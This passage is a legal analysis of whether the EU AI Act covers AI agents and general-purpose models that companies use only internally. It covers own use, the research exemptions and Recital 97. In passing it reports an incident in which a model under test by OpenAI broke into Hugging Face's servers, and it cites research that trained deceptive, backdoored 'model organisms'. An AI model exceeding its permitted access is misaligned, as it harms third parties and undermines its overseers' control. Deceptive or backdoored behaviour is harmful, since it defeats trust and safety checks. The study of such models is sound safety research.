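The example agent writes code and runs experiments, and its users may later give it a job its developers didn't anticipate. The company could argue that such a system has no intended purpose and so can't be put into service for one. A company that sells an open-ended chatbot can't use this argument to avoid the Act, because the definition of placing on the market doesn't mention a purpose.

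The wording of Article 3(12) gives the objection some support. It refers to the use specified in the provider's instructions, promotional or sales materials, and technical documentation. An internal tool has no sales materials, and its instructions may be only a page on the company intranet.

Pistillo replies that if a provider intended to deploy a system internally, internal deployment is arguably its intended purpose. But "internal" describes who uses the system, not what they use it for, and Article 3(12) refers to a specific context and conditions of use. A more convincing reply is that the company intends the agent to do research engineering for its staff. That purpose is broad, but Recital 100 describes general-purpose AI systems as able to serve a variety of purposes, so the Act's drafters did not expect every system to have a single narrow purpose.

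Missing documents also give a company only a limited defence. According to Paul, Weiss, the Commission's guidelines base the intended purpose on the information that the provider supplies and on the broader context. The European Commission's general guide accepts the product's "ordinary use as determined by the design and construction" as an alternative to what the manufacturer wrote. An agent's design includes its permissions, so a company that lets its agent launch training runs on the cluster can't easily claim that it never meant the agent to do so. If a lack of paperwork were enough to take a system outside the definition, the companies that documented their systems least would have the fewest duties.

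Some internal systems don't raise the problem because their purpose is clear. Pistillo mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent for designing algorithms. Google DeepMind has reported that the agent made Google's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the language models that AlphaEvolve itself runs on.

A broad purpose can even hurt the company. If the agent is meant to help with research in general, almost any real task it performs is use for its intended purpose, so the company may have put it into service earlier than it would have with a narrower tool.

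### When a trial becomes first use

The date of first use is the weakest part of the own-use argument, because companies seldom move from testing to use on a particular day. Anthropic, for example, described its early use of Claude Opus 4.6 as "provisional internal use and evaluation", which covers both work and testing.

If a company is going to release a system anyway, counting internal use may make the Act apply only a few months sooner. Pistillo cites a May 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Counting internal use matters more if the company never releases the system, because internal use may then be the only event that can make the Act apply.

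Under the European Commission's general rule, a product is put into service when it is first used for its intended purpose. Lifts and equivalent products are put into service earlier, as soon as first use is possible. The lift rule would be easy to enforce for software, because the date a company opened a system to its staff is in its access records. But under that rule, creating a test account would also count as putting the system into service, and the Commission doesn't suggest extending the rule to other products.

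Under the general rule, whether a company is testing the agent or using it depends on the purpose of the work. Engineers are testing the agent when they give it problems with known answers to see how many it solves, and using it when they merge its code into the software that will train the next model. A company could argue that a trial on real work is the only good test of a coding agent, which is partly true. One workable criterion would be whether someone would otherwise have had to do the job. If so, the company is relying on the agent, even if it calls the work a trial.

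Article 3(11) sets no minimum number of users or hours, and "first use" suggests that one real task by one engineer is enough. On that reading, neither a gradual rollout nor the label "provisional" postpones the date on which the system is put into service.

The company might answer that a model still in training is an unfinished product. The Commission's exclusion for pre-production test units would fit a snapshot that a few evaluators examine and then discard, but it fits much less well if a department uses the snapshot for its daily work. Under Article 3(1), an AI system may also adapt after deployment, so a system that is still changing may already have been put into service.

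The own-use argument depends on a first use, so it is of limited help with accidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. A model can be dangerous while its developer is still finding out what it can do, and a duty that begins with first use comes too late for that period unless the Act requires the developer to prepare for first use.

### Whether placing on the market also covers own use

Pistillo also considers a bolder argument, that internal use counts as placing on the market. This would add little for AI systems, because the own-use wording already leads to a similar result. But it could matter a great deal for general-purpose models, since for those models Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market.

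Articles 3(9) and 3(10) closely follow the standard definitions, which require supply in the course of a commercial activity. Pistillo again treats supply as making available and interprets "commercial activity" broadly. The Blue Guide explains the term as providing goods in a business-related context. A 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation goes further and includes goods for use in the trader's own business. If the AI Act uses the term in the same way, a company that gives its staff an AI system for their work has placed it on the market. Pistillo also points to the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models, which include internal processes among their examples.

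The deforestation regulation is poor evidence that "commercial activity" in the AI Act covers use in a company's own business. That regulation defines the term for its own purposes and includes such use in the definition. The AI Act has no such definition, although its definition of putting into service does include own use. Pistillo himself notes that a recital to the Product Liability Directive treats commercial activity differently for free and open-source software, so EU law has no settled meaning of the term that could be applied to the AI Act.

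The wording of the Blue Guide also counts against his view. For placing on the market, the European Commission requires a transfer of "ownership, possession or any other property right". The passage on making available refers slightly more loosely to "any other right", but it still requires two persons. An engineer with a login doesn't own or possess the agent, and the employer's permission to use it at work is hard to describe as a property right.

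The guide's exclusion of own-use products has an exception for laws that cover own use. The AI Act does, so the exclusion may not apply to it, which could support Pistillo's reading. According to a footnote, some laws also treat own use as "equivalent to" placing on the market. But treating two events as equivalent means attaching the same legal consequences to both, and they can still be different events. The passage on putting into service confirms this by listing own-use products among those that nobody has placed on the market before they are put into service.

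One example in the guide supports the broad reading. Cooley reported that the sixth example in section 2.12, which the Commission added in 2022, suggests that a manufacturer places products on the market when it supplies them for its own employees to use. The law firm found this hard to reconcile with the own-use exclusion. A company's lawyer would cite the exclusion and an authority would cite the example, but neither could win on the guide alone because it isn't binding. The exclusion carries more weight because it is a long-standing general rule that the Commission kept in the same revision.

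The main difficulty, which Pistillo acknowledges, is that if placing on the market included use in the provider's own business, putting into service would differ from it only in that it could also happen outside a business context. He accepts that this may not fit the natural meaning of the words and that interpreters may therefore reject the reading. He also notes that Article 3(11) refers to use "in the Union" and Article 3(10) to use "on the Union market", which suggests that the drafters had different events in mind.

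The broad reading would also be hard to confine to the AI Act, because the Cyber Resilience Act and the General Product Safety Regulation use the same standard wording about supply in the course of a commercial activity. If that wording covered a company's own business, the Cyber Resilience Act would apply to in-house development tools, which the Commission's staff have said are outside it. Lawmakers would also have had no reason to add special own-use rules for machinery, measuring instruments and civil explosives, since the standard wording would already have covered own use.

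## The view that internal research was left out on purpose

Even if own use counts as putting into service, the company in the example could still argue that its agent's work is research, and the AI Act excludes some research. On this view, lawmakers knew that developers experiment on their own premises and chose not to interfere until a developer supplies something to others.

The view relies on two exclusions. Article 2(6) excludes from the Act any AI system or model, including its output, that a developer builds "specifically" for scientific research and development and puts into service for that "sole purpose". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) calls the first the scientific-use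 exemption and the second the development-phase exemption. A finished system in daily use can stay outside the Act under Article 2(6) if its only purpose is scientific research and development. Article 2(8) also covers commercial projects, but only until the system goes on the market or into service.

The research exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory but, as Meszaros and colleagues note, does not define real-world conditions. In medicine the boundary is fairly clear, because a diagnostic tool leaves the laboratory when a hospital installs it. A coding agent may have no such boundary, since the company can test it on the same cluster where it will later work. If OpenAI was still testing the model that broke into Hugging Face, the exemption would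 apply unless an authority could show that the test took place in real-world conditions. It is hard to say whether a test that reaches another company's servers meets that description.

### How the exclusions entered the Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no general exclusion for research, only a sentence in one recital to keep the ban on manipulative systems from stifling legitimate research. In October, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, asked the other governments for drafting suggestions, and 18 member states replied. On 29 November, Slovenia circulated a compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), with early versions of both research exclusions.

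The reasons given in a new recital are that the regulation should respect freedom of science and not undermine research and development. Ministers were also worried about cost and, according to the Council of the EU's progress report from the week before, had asked for more work on the Act's scope and for limits on the burden on smaller companies. The presidency presented the research exclusion as a clarification, and its report does not record which governments wanted it. *Eyes of a peacock's feather*, a commentary on the compromise text, welcomed the exclusion because the original draft was ambiguous about research and likely to burden universities and smaller companies.

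The Council kept the exclusion for research-only systems in its December 2022 negotiating position, according to the European Commission's *Council of EU* page. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act*, a side-by-side comparison of the drafts, lists research recitals from both the Council and Parliament.

Lawmakers broadened the development-phase exclusion during the legislative process. McCann FitzGerald's *Council Publishes Proposed Amendments to Draft AI Regulation* sets out the 2021 version, which excluded research only in so far as it did not lead to or entail placing a system on the market or putting it into service. On a strict reading, this did not cover a company developing a system that it went on to sell. Under Recital 25 of the final Act, even product-oriented research is excluded until the resulting system is placed on the market or put into service.

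That change is the best evidence that lawmakers left company research out of the Act on purpose. But it only affects when the Act starts to apply to a new product. It does not exempt the AI tools a company already uses to develop that product. The 2021 text that introduced the exclusion also expressly kept "any other AI system" used for research under the regulation.

The 2021 text is poor evidence of what lawmakers wanted for today's frontier companies. Under another article of the same draft, supplying or using a general-purpose AI system would not have triggered any of the Act's requirements, so the governments did not need to decide whether a research exclusion should cover an internal agent built on a general-purpose model. Lawmakers later added rules for such models and added the words "or AI models" to Article 2(6).

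### Support for a wide reading

On a wide reading, a company's research is scientific even if the company hopes to profit from it, so a system that staff use only for research stays outside the Act. The strongest support for this reading is Recital 109, which concerns general-purpose models. Under that recital, people who "develop or use" models for scientific research need not comply. A company could argue from the "or" that using a model for science is enough, whatever the model was developed for. But Article 2(6) requires that a system be both developed and put into service for a scientific purpose. Pistillo cites a line of Court of Justice judgments that a recital cannot derogate from an act's provisions, so the "or" in Recital 109 cannot override the "and" in Article 2(6).

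Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, come close to a wide reading when they describe putting into operation as "actual use beyond research and testing". On that description, an agent that only does research is never put into service. This is hard to reconcile with Article 2(6), which refers to systems put into service for research. They also think the protection ends once someone uses a system in a real environment with real data, as happens every day when an agent works on a company's actual code.

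Several scholars concerned about research freedom complain instead that the Act protects too little. Kostov (2026) argues that even a complete exclusion can seem inadequate if it covers only research for the "sole purpose" of science. Bizzaro and Napolitano call the split between commercial and non-commercial research outdated and ask for safe harbours, conditions under which researchers could be sure that the Act did not apply. Michèle Finck's *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* (2025) makes a related argument. According to the University of Tübingen's summary, Finck, a law professor there, finds the exemptions ambiguous and difficult to apply, doubts that they give researchers the safe space lawmakers envisioned, and calls for clearer guidance.

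These are good reasons to amend or explain the Act, but they don't show that the Act already exempts a company's agent. If anything, someone who complains that the exclusion is too narrow accepts much of the narrow reading.

The exclusions also favour secrecy, because an academic who shares a model may lose an exclusion that a company keeps if it builds the same model and shows it to nobody. In *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), Wernick and Meding object that the Act's drafters did not account for researchers publishing on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face alongside scientific papers. Pistillo cites Hacker, Engel and Mauer's argument that a public release probably cannot have research as its sole purpose.

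### Multi-purpose systems and product research

The narrow reading relies on the words "specifically" and "sole", which Pistillo takes to mean that a developer must build the system or model for scientific research and use it for nothing else. Recital 25 supports this reading by keeping "any other AI system that may be used for the conduct of any research" under the Act. Meszaros and colleagues give the example of a university that buys a company's lung cancer diagnosis system and uses it only for research. The system is not exempt, because the company did not develop it solely for research.

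Meszaros and colleagues are less sure about a developer who starts building a diagnostic tool, changes plans and finishes it purely for research. The Act does not settle whether research must be the sole purpose throughout the project. They also worry that a company could present a commercial project as science until the product was ready to sell, since intentions are hard to prove.

An AI agent built only for research might meet the "specifically" and "sole" requirements of Article 2(6) and still fall outside the exemption because its research is not "scientific". Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately and protects it only until the resulting system is placed on the market or put into service. If every kind of research counted as scientific under Article 2(6), this separate treatment would have little effect.

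The company could instead rely on Article 2(8), which excludes development work on a model that the company has not released. That exclusion covers the agent's work when it helps to train the next model. But the agent is a different system, and on the own-use view the company has already put it into service. The same work can therefore be excluded as development of the next model and still be regulated as use of the agent.

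Article 2(6) also exempts the "output" of research systems, so a company might claim that everything its exempt research system produces is exempt too, including an AI model that succeeds it. Recital 25 makes this claim difficult, because a company must comply with the Act when it puts into service a system that results from research and falls within the Act's scope.

It is less clear whether the exclusion in Article 2(8) covers all development work before that point. Pistillo divides development into experimentation and planning, pre-training to produce a base model, and post-training to improve it. The ordinary meaning of "any research, testing or development activity" suggests that the exclusion covers all three stages, as long as nobody is already relying on the model for other work.

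### The comparison with chemicals law

The AI Act does not define scientific research or product-oriented research. To separate them, Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction and exempts scientific research from some of its duties. REACH defines scientific research and development as scientific experimentation, analysis or research under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance a year. It defines product and process orientated research as scientific development related to product development or the further development of a substance.

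Under the European Chemicals Agency's guidance, scientific research includes experiments and analysis at laboratory scale, while product-oriented research includes scaling up a production process in a pilot plant or improving it in full-scale production. Conditions count as controlled if procedures minimise or control the exposure of people and the environment, for instance by letting only qualified staff handle the substance and by collecting the waste.

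Pistillo draws two tests from this, scale and purpose. Under these tests, scientific AI research takes place at laboratory scale in controlled conditions and does not aim to improve AI capabilities, products or the training process. One of his examples is mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a model computes its answers. In one such study, OpenAI trained models similar to the outdated GPT-2 and forced most of their weights (numerical parameters) to zero so that researchers could trace the computation more easily. Another example is a model that Google DeepMind and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute built to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies. Pistillo classifies training methods that fix weaknesses in current AI systems, and ways to use graphics processors more efficiently, as product-oriented research.

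The comparison with REACH supports the scale test better than the purpose test. REACH's definition of scientific research does not mention a purpose, so a paint company testing a few grams of a possible new pigment seems to fit it. The case for a purpose test in the AI Act comes mainly from Recital 25. The problem with a scale test is that REACH's one-tonne limit has no obvious equivalent in AI. Computing power is the natural measure, but Pistillo does not suggest a threshold.

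Controlled conditions are the most useful part of the analogy. Pistillo suggests that control may be one reason the law regulates scientific research more lightly, since an accident in a properly controlled experiment should do less damage. A model on an isolated machine with a few authorised users is comparable to a chemical in a laboratory, while an agent that can change a company's code and start jobs on its main cluster is closer to a chemical on a production line.

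Pistillo himself raises the objection that scientific projects can be very large. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, does not develop products, yet about 3,000 people signed the paper in which one of its experiments announced the Higgs boson. If advanced AI can speed up such work, a strict size limit would deny the research exclusion to some of the most valuable science, although the EU treaties make promoting research an objective. Size is therefore better treated as evidence of whether a project is research than as a condition for the exclusion.

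Data protection law offers more support for the wide reading. Recital 159 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) calls for a broad interpretation of scientific research that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research, and does not mention scale. Under that interpretation, a company's work on better training methods could easily count as scientific research. Finck and other scholars have compared the recital with the AI Act.

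But the GDPR relaxes only particular rules for research and leaves the rest in force. According to Bizzaro and Napolitano, researchers may reuse data for scientific purposes, subject to strict requirements such as anonymisation and proportionality assessments. Article 2(6), by contrast, exempts the research it covers from the whole AI Act, so a definition that suits the GDPR can be much too broad for a complete exclusion. Meszaros and colleagues also note that EU law has no harmonised definition of scientific research, so a court would not have to take the term's meaning from either the GDPR or REACH.

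The GDPR comparison does show that a company's research isn't disqualified merely because the company pays for it. Meszaros and colleagues reach the same result under the AI Act, treating public or private status as at most an indication. The work must be exclusively scientific, which can be hard to know in advance because research into how models learn may later improve a product. Pistillo gives the example of an AI system that devises and tests a new way of learning, which its developer then adopts for future models. A company could reasonably treat the original experiments as science and apply the Act from the time it gives the system a product-related job.

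### Three uses inside a company

A safety team might train a small model to deceive its users in order to study how deception arises. Researchers call such a model a "model organism". In one experiment that Pistillo cites, Hubinger and colleagues trained models with hidden backdoors and then applied safety training to see whether the backdoor behaviour persisted. A model organism is outside the Act on both readings, provided that the team built it for the study and uses it for nothing else.

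The answer is less certain if the company later uses the deceptive model to test its safety checks before every commercial release. Under the European Chemicals Agency's guidance, routine quality control at laboratory scale counts as scientific research, which would favour the company. But regular testing of products for sale looks product-oriented under Recital 25. The company would have a stronger case if it kept the research model separate and built another for release testing.

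The two readings differ most over an agent that improves the company's training code. On the wide reading, the agent does applied research in computer science, and the company's commercial motive is irrelevant. The narrow reading treats faster or cheaper training as a product improvement, like the better use of graphics processors in Pistillo's example. The narrow reading is stronger here because it gives effect to Recital 25's separate treatment of product-oriented research. On either reading, the agent falls outside the research exclusion if staff also use it for unrelated work, such as fixing bugs in the public chatbot, because research is then no longer its sole purpose.

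The company might respond by splitting the agent in two and giving one version only research tasks. Meszaros and colleagues describe a similar tactic for medical AI, in which a developer declares one part of a system for real-world testing and keeps the others in the laboratory. The research version would then meet the "sole" requirement, but improvements to the training code would be just as product-oriented as before.

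Suppose the company builds a system solely to analyse protein structures for a biology project and puts its general-purpose model inside it. Pistillo suggests that, because Article 2(6) refers to systems "or" models, each might qualify for the exclusion separately. The system would then be outside the Act even though the model inside it was not specifically developed for research. He notes that another commentary on Article 2 takes a different view.

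Treating the model and the system separately seems better. If a general-purpose model disqualified every system containing it, a university could lose the exclusion by building a research tool on a commercial model. If a research-only system exempted the model inside it, a company could take its most capable model outside the Act by building one scientific tool with it. Recital 109 might support exempting the model when someone uses it only for science, but that argument fails once the company also uses the model to write product code. The system for biologists would then be exempt, while the model's status would depend on whether the company had placed it on the market.

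## Whether a model used only inside a company counts as placed on the market

The own-use argument concerns AI systems, such as the agent in the example. It doesn't establish whether the company has duties for the general-purpose model inside the agent, because the AI Act regulates models separately and under a different trigger. The company could accept that the Act covers its agent and still deny that it has any duties for the model.

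### Different triggers for systems and models

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market. On the simplest reading, a company's internal use can bring an AI system within the Act, but not a general-purpose model.

The Act omits putting into service for general-purpose models too often for the omission to be a drafting error. Under Article 1(2), the Act sets rules for placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, but for general-purpose models it sets rules only for placing them on the market. Article 3(3) makes a company a provider if it places a system or model on the market "or puts the AI system into service". The definition of putting into service covers only systems, as do the rules on deployers and on foreign companies whose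 systems produce output that people use in the EU. Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows changes to other definitions but none to these provisions.

The drafters were less careful in the research exclusions, Articles 2(6) and 2(8), which refer to both AI systems and AI models being put into service. If a model cannot be put into service, those words have no effect for models, so an authority could argue that lawmakers assumed internal use of a model would count as putting it into service. But lawmakers often draft exclusions more broadly than necessary, and a loosely worded exclusion is a weak basis for imposing a duty.

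Pistillo speculates that lawmakers may have seen no need to mention putting a model into service, because a model can do little until someone builds it into a system, and the Act already covers putting systems into service.

### Models used for research before marketing

The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before their developer places them on the market. During that period, the company has no general-purpose AI model in the legal sense. Article 2(8), by contrast, exempts an activity, such as testing, rather than the model itself.

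Taken literally, "used for research" covers both models that researchers study and models that they use as research tools, such as the one in the example, which does research every day. The rest of the wording points to models under study. Prototyping is something developers do to a model, and the word "before" suggests a stage the model goes through on its way to the market. Recital 97 also limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A model that fixes bugs in the company's public chatbot between experiments does not meet that condition.

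Even on a generous reading, the exclusion in Article 3(63) lasts only until the company places the model on the market. If building the model into a working agent counts as placing it on the market, the exclusion ended when the engineers began using the agent. Otherwise the model could stay in its research stage for years. The exclusion therefore cannot settle whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market, because how long it lasts depends on the answer.

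### A company's own model in its own system

Recital 97 may answer the question. It repeats the rule in Article 2(1)(a) that the duties on models apply once a provider has placed the model on the market. It then says that when a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and makes that system available on the market or puts it into service, "that model should be considered to be placed on the market", and the duties on models "continue to apply" alongside those on systems.

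Pistillo finds this a more persuasive way to cover internal models than stretching the definition of placing on the market to include use in the provider's own business. He argues that companies get useful work out of a general-purpose model only by connecting it to tools, data and permissions, which makes it part of a system. Once the company puts that system into service for its own use, he says, Recital 97 treats the model as placed on the market. The law firm Taylor Wessing summarises the recital in the same way.

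In the example, the company built both the model and the agent. If the company puts the agent into service when the Dublin engineers first use it for a real task, it also places the model on the market at that moment, although nobody outside the company has used the model. But if "own use" in Article 3(11) covered only systems that a contractor builds to order, the company would not have put the agent into service, and Recital 97 would not apply to the model.

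The sentence makes better sense if it also covers models that have not reached the market in any other way. If a model is already on the market, there is no reason to say that it should be "considered" to be placed there. A company's lawyer would point instead to the word "continue", because duties can continue only if they have already begun. On that reading, the sentence may concern only a model that is already on the market and that its provider later builds into a system. It would then stop the provider from claiming that the duties on the model end once it is part of the system.

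The company could also argue that the sentence applies only to "the provider of a general-purpose AI model", and that a developer becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market. On that strict reading, the sentence could never apply to a model's first appearance, even inside a chatbot sold to millions of people. The drafters more likely used "provider" loosely to mean the developer.

If Pistillo is right, few working models remain outside the Act. He cites the Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system, under which a system needs hardware and software components, including interfaces for input and output. A set of parameters saved on a server has none of these, but an engineer who gives the model work has to use some interface, even if only a command line. The models left outside the Act would mostly be those still in training or those that researchers are evaluating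 before anyone relies on them.

Pistillo also argues that if the Act did not apply to internal general-purpose models or the systems that contain them, the most capable models would be regulated most lightly, because the Act would still apply to internal systems built on narrower models. His example of a narrower model is AlphaFold, a protein-structure prediction model that Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs have used in-house. This is a good argument against excluding the whole system, but Article 2(1)(a) doesn't require that exclusion. A court could hold that the Act covers the system but that the separate duties on models don't yet apply.

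The word "own" matters if different companies in a group build the model and the system. If the US parent trains the model and the Irish subsidiary builds the agent, neither has put its own model into its own system, but the parent has supplied the model to another company. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, as summarised in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a developer is the model's provider if it first supplies the model to a company in the EU that builds it into a system. The parent could argue, as it could under the Cyber Resilience Act, that sharing within a group isn't a commercial supply, but that would be a strange description of a tool the whole business depends on.

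The 2026 amendments show that lawmakers had such groups in mind. Recital 31 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, exclusive competence over systems whose provider belongs to the same undertaking as the provider of the underlying model. This competence extends to "deployers within the same undertaking", so lawmakers evidently expected AI companies to use their own systems and wanted one authority to supervise that use. But the recital concerns which authority is responsible, and it would make sense even if it applied only to systems that the company also sells.

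### The exemption for internal processes

Recital 97 also provides that the duties on models should "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", as long as these are not "essential for providing a product or a service" to outsiders and do not affect anyone's rights.

| Is the process essential to a product or service for third parties? | Does it affect people's rights? | Does the exemption hold? | Illustration |
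|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | A model sorts the company's old technical notes |
| No | Yes | No | A model ranks applicants for a job at the company |
| Yes | No | No | A model runs a weather-data service for other businesses |
| Yes | Yes | No | A model decides customers' insurance claims |

The exemption is good evidence that lawmakers expected some internal use to trigger the duties on models, because otherwise they would have had no reason to exempt part of it. A company could argue from the words "in any case" that the sentence was only meant as reassurance. But lawmakers who wanted to reassure companies about all internal use would not have attached two conditions.

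Failing the exemption doesn't by itself create a duty. In Recital 97, the sentence about a company's own system brings a model within the Act, and the exemption then releases models whose internal use is harmless. If the company has not built a model into any system, the duties would need some other basis.

Recital 97 also provides that general-purpose models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, because of the harm they could do. If "always" overrides the exemption, a frontier company cannot use the exemption for its most capable models, even for a task as minor as sorting old notes. The company would argue that no obligation is "relevant" until the model is on the market. That argument works for a model still in training, but it is much weaker for a model inside a finished agent, because the recital treats that model as placed on the market.

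The strict reading of "always" fits the purpose of the rules on systemic risk, since a model can be just as dangerous when its task is unimportant to customers. On that reading, the test of what is essential matters only for general-purpose models below the systemic-risk level. But the Commission's published explanations of the test don't make this distinction, so companies with models above that level will probably still rely on the test.

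### The Commission's internal-processes example

The European Commission explained how it reads these provisions in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties on models began to apply. Freshfields lists the guidelines' examples of how a provider can first make a model available on the EU market. Most are familiar forms of supply, such as a download, a cloud service or a mobile app. The last is using the model in an in-house process that is essential to a product or service the company provides to others, or that affects the rights of people in the Union.

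Recital 97 exempts a company from duties when it uses a model for certain internal processes, but the Commission's guidelines treat using a model for any other internal process as placing it on the market. This doesn't follow from the recital, because exempting some internal uses doesn't mean that all others create duties. The Commission could defend the example as a short way of combining the exemption with the recital's sentence on a company's own system. But the guidelines list building a model into one's own system as a separate case, which suggests that the internal-processes example is meant to apply even without a finished system.

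Unlike the recital's exemption, the example also refers to people in the Union, and it doesn't mention where the company's staff are. If a company in California used an unreleased model to run a service for customers in Germany, the Commission could argue that the example applies, even though no one in Europe had access to the model. The company would reply that the Act requires a placing on the market in the Union, and that its customers received a service, not a model. The Commission would have an easier case with the Dublin office, because people there use the model directly.

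Releasing one version of a model may also place the internal version on the market. According to Freshfields, the Commission counts a model's life from its first large pre-training run and treats it as the same model throughout its development, marketing and use, unless another company significantly modifies it. If a frontier company sells a chatbot and keeps an internal version that complies with any request, the two are therefore probably versions of one model that is on the market, provided both came from the same run. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, the Commission treats variants of a program as separate products. The dispute over internal processes is mainly about models that the company has not released in any version.

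A law-firm note, Mondaq (2026), dates the Commission's guidelines on the scope of the general-purpose rules to 18 July 2026, which could mean that the Commission has since changed its position. The year is probably a slip, because Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) and the Commission itself both give 18 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidelines on scope of obligations for general-purpose AI models* numbers the document C(2025) 5045, while Pistillo cites C(2025) 7719, but both numbers belong to 2025. There may be two because the Commission lists its approval of the draft text separately from the guidelines in all 24 official languages. Orrick expected the guidelines to change as the technology develops, but the only evidence of a revision in July 2026 is the date in the Mondaq note.

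### Whether a coding or research model is essential

Recital 97 doesn't define "essential", and the European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the word without explaining it. Some cases are still easy. A model that checks every request to a public chatbot for signs of abuse is internal, since customers never see it, but the chatbot depends on it. A model that drafts the minutes of staff meetings is not essential to anything customers buy.

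It is harder to say whether a model that writes most of a company's code is essential. The case for calling it essential is that a software company's customers receive that code, so the model does much of the work of making the product. The company may also have stopped hiring programmers because it has the model, and losing it could then delay security fixes and new versions that customers have paid for.

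The case against relies on the words "for providing". If the company switched off the coding model, its customers could still use the software, because the finished code runs without it. People also wrote such code by hand until recently and could do so again, though more slowly and at greater cost. On this view, the model is valuable but not "essential", which is the stricter test lawmakers chose.

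A process could be treated as essential if the company couldn't meet its existing commitments to customers after losing the model, using only the staff and tools it has. This would be more workable than either side's test taken to its extreme. Almost no process would be essential if the model had to have no substitute, because a company can nearly always hire people or buy another firm's model. But if it were enough that the company would do worse without the model, almost every process would qualify, because companies don't usually pay to run models that make no difference.

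Under that test, the share of code that a model writes is a poor guide to whether it is essential. A model that writes 90% of the code for a stable product might not be essential, because experienced staff could maintain the product for months without it, whereas a model might be essential despite writing very little code if it finds and repairs faults in a live service every night. The answer can also change without any decision by the company, and without anyone outside seeing it, as engineers leave or forget how the older parts of the program work.

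A model that helps train the company's next product raises a different problem, because there is no product to provide yet. The company can argue that "providing a product or a service" refers to what customers can get now. Every successful research project is essential to some future product, so if future products counted, hardly any research would fall within the exemption. Counting them would also fit poorly with Article 3(63), in which lawmakers tried to exempt research and prototyping from the duties on models.

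An authority's best reply is that some internal models contribute to the product being sold. Developers can use one model to write training examples for another, or to grade its answers during training. Without the first model, the second would behave differently or might not exist. The exemption also covers only "purely" internal processes, and producing training material for a commercial model is hard to describe as purely internal once that model is on sale.

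The company has the better argument while the new product is still in development. The authority's case is stronger after release if the company keeps using the older model to update the product, because that work supports a service customers already have. But an authority that accepted this distinction would start supervising a model used for AI research only after the model had made its main contribution. That is a poor result for anyone worried about AI systems improving their successors, and it makes the sentence on systemic risk in Recital 97 more important than the test of what is essential.

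The condition about people's rights may exclude more internal uses from the exemption than the word "essential" does. A model that assesses engineers' performance clearly affects them. An agent that only writes code may not affect anyone's rights, but it could come across personal data in the company's files. If any contact with personal data were enough to fail the condition, the exemption would cover very little. It seems more sensible to ask whether the task is likely to have a real effect on someone, such as a refused job or an exposed medical record. The condition covers only natural persons, so damage to another company's servers would not count unless it also affected individuals, for example by exposing users' data.

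### The legal weight of recitals and guidelines

The rule on a company's own system, the exemption for internal processes and the sentence on systemic risk are all in a recital, not in the Act's articles on scope. In *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989), the Court of Justice held that a recital may "cast light on the interpretation to be given to a legal rule" but cannot itself be such a rule. In *Nilsson* (1998), it held that a recital has no binding force and cannot justify departing from an act's provisions. Later judgments, including *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005) and *Karen Millen Fashions* (2014), added that a recital cannot support a reading clearly contrary to a provision's wording. The most recent judgment Pistillo cites for this line is *Secab* (2026).

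Pistillo cites *Casa Fleischhandels* to support using Recital 97 to interpret the Act's definitions. The recital can help to show what placing a model on the market involves, because the Act doesn't define "supply" or "commercial activity". For example, it confirms what most people would assume, that customers who buy a chatbot receive the use of the model along with the system.

The argument for covering a company's own use of a model relies more heavily on the recital. No one outside the company receives anything, and Article 2(1)(a) covers putting into service only for systems, not for models. The recital would have to supply the event that the article omits, which comes close to creating a rule. A court could still accept this as a reading of "making available" that the text doesn't clearly rule out, especially since Parliament and the Council adopted the recital together with the articles.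 But that reading would leave the distinction between systems and models in Article 2(1)(a) with little effect. This is the step in the argument for covering internal models that is most likely to fail in court.

The same case law limits how far companies can rely on Recital 97. A company cannot dismiss the recital's sentence on models integrated into a provider's own system as non-binding and then rely on its exemption for internal processes. If the articles cover a model used internally, then under *Nilsson* the recital cannot exempt it. The company's safer argument is that the articles never covered the model, in which case it does not need the exemption.

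The Commission's guidelines have even less authority. The Commission says they aren't legally binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines can explain the articles but cannot add to the events the articles list. Their internal-processes example is further removed from the articles than the recital is, because it turns the recital's non-binding exemption into a form of placing on the market.

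The guidelines matter more in practice than their legal status suggests. The Commission alone enforces the duties on general-purpose models, has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. A company that runs an unreleased model behind its services can disagree with the example, but it may have to argue its position in court after the Commission has opened a case.

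## Which duties would follow if internal use were covered

Suppose the company in the example loses every argument so far, and the Dublin engineers' first real task counts as both putting the agent into service and placing the model inside it on the market. The company would have few duties for the agent, because the AI Act reserves most of its requirements for systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring or border control. It would have many more duties for the model, and if it already sells another version of the same model, or plans to, most of them would apply even if it had won the argument about own use.

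### The Dublin agent as an AI system

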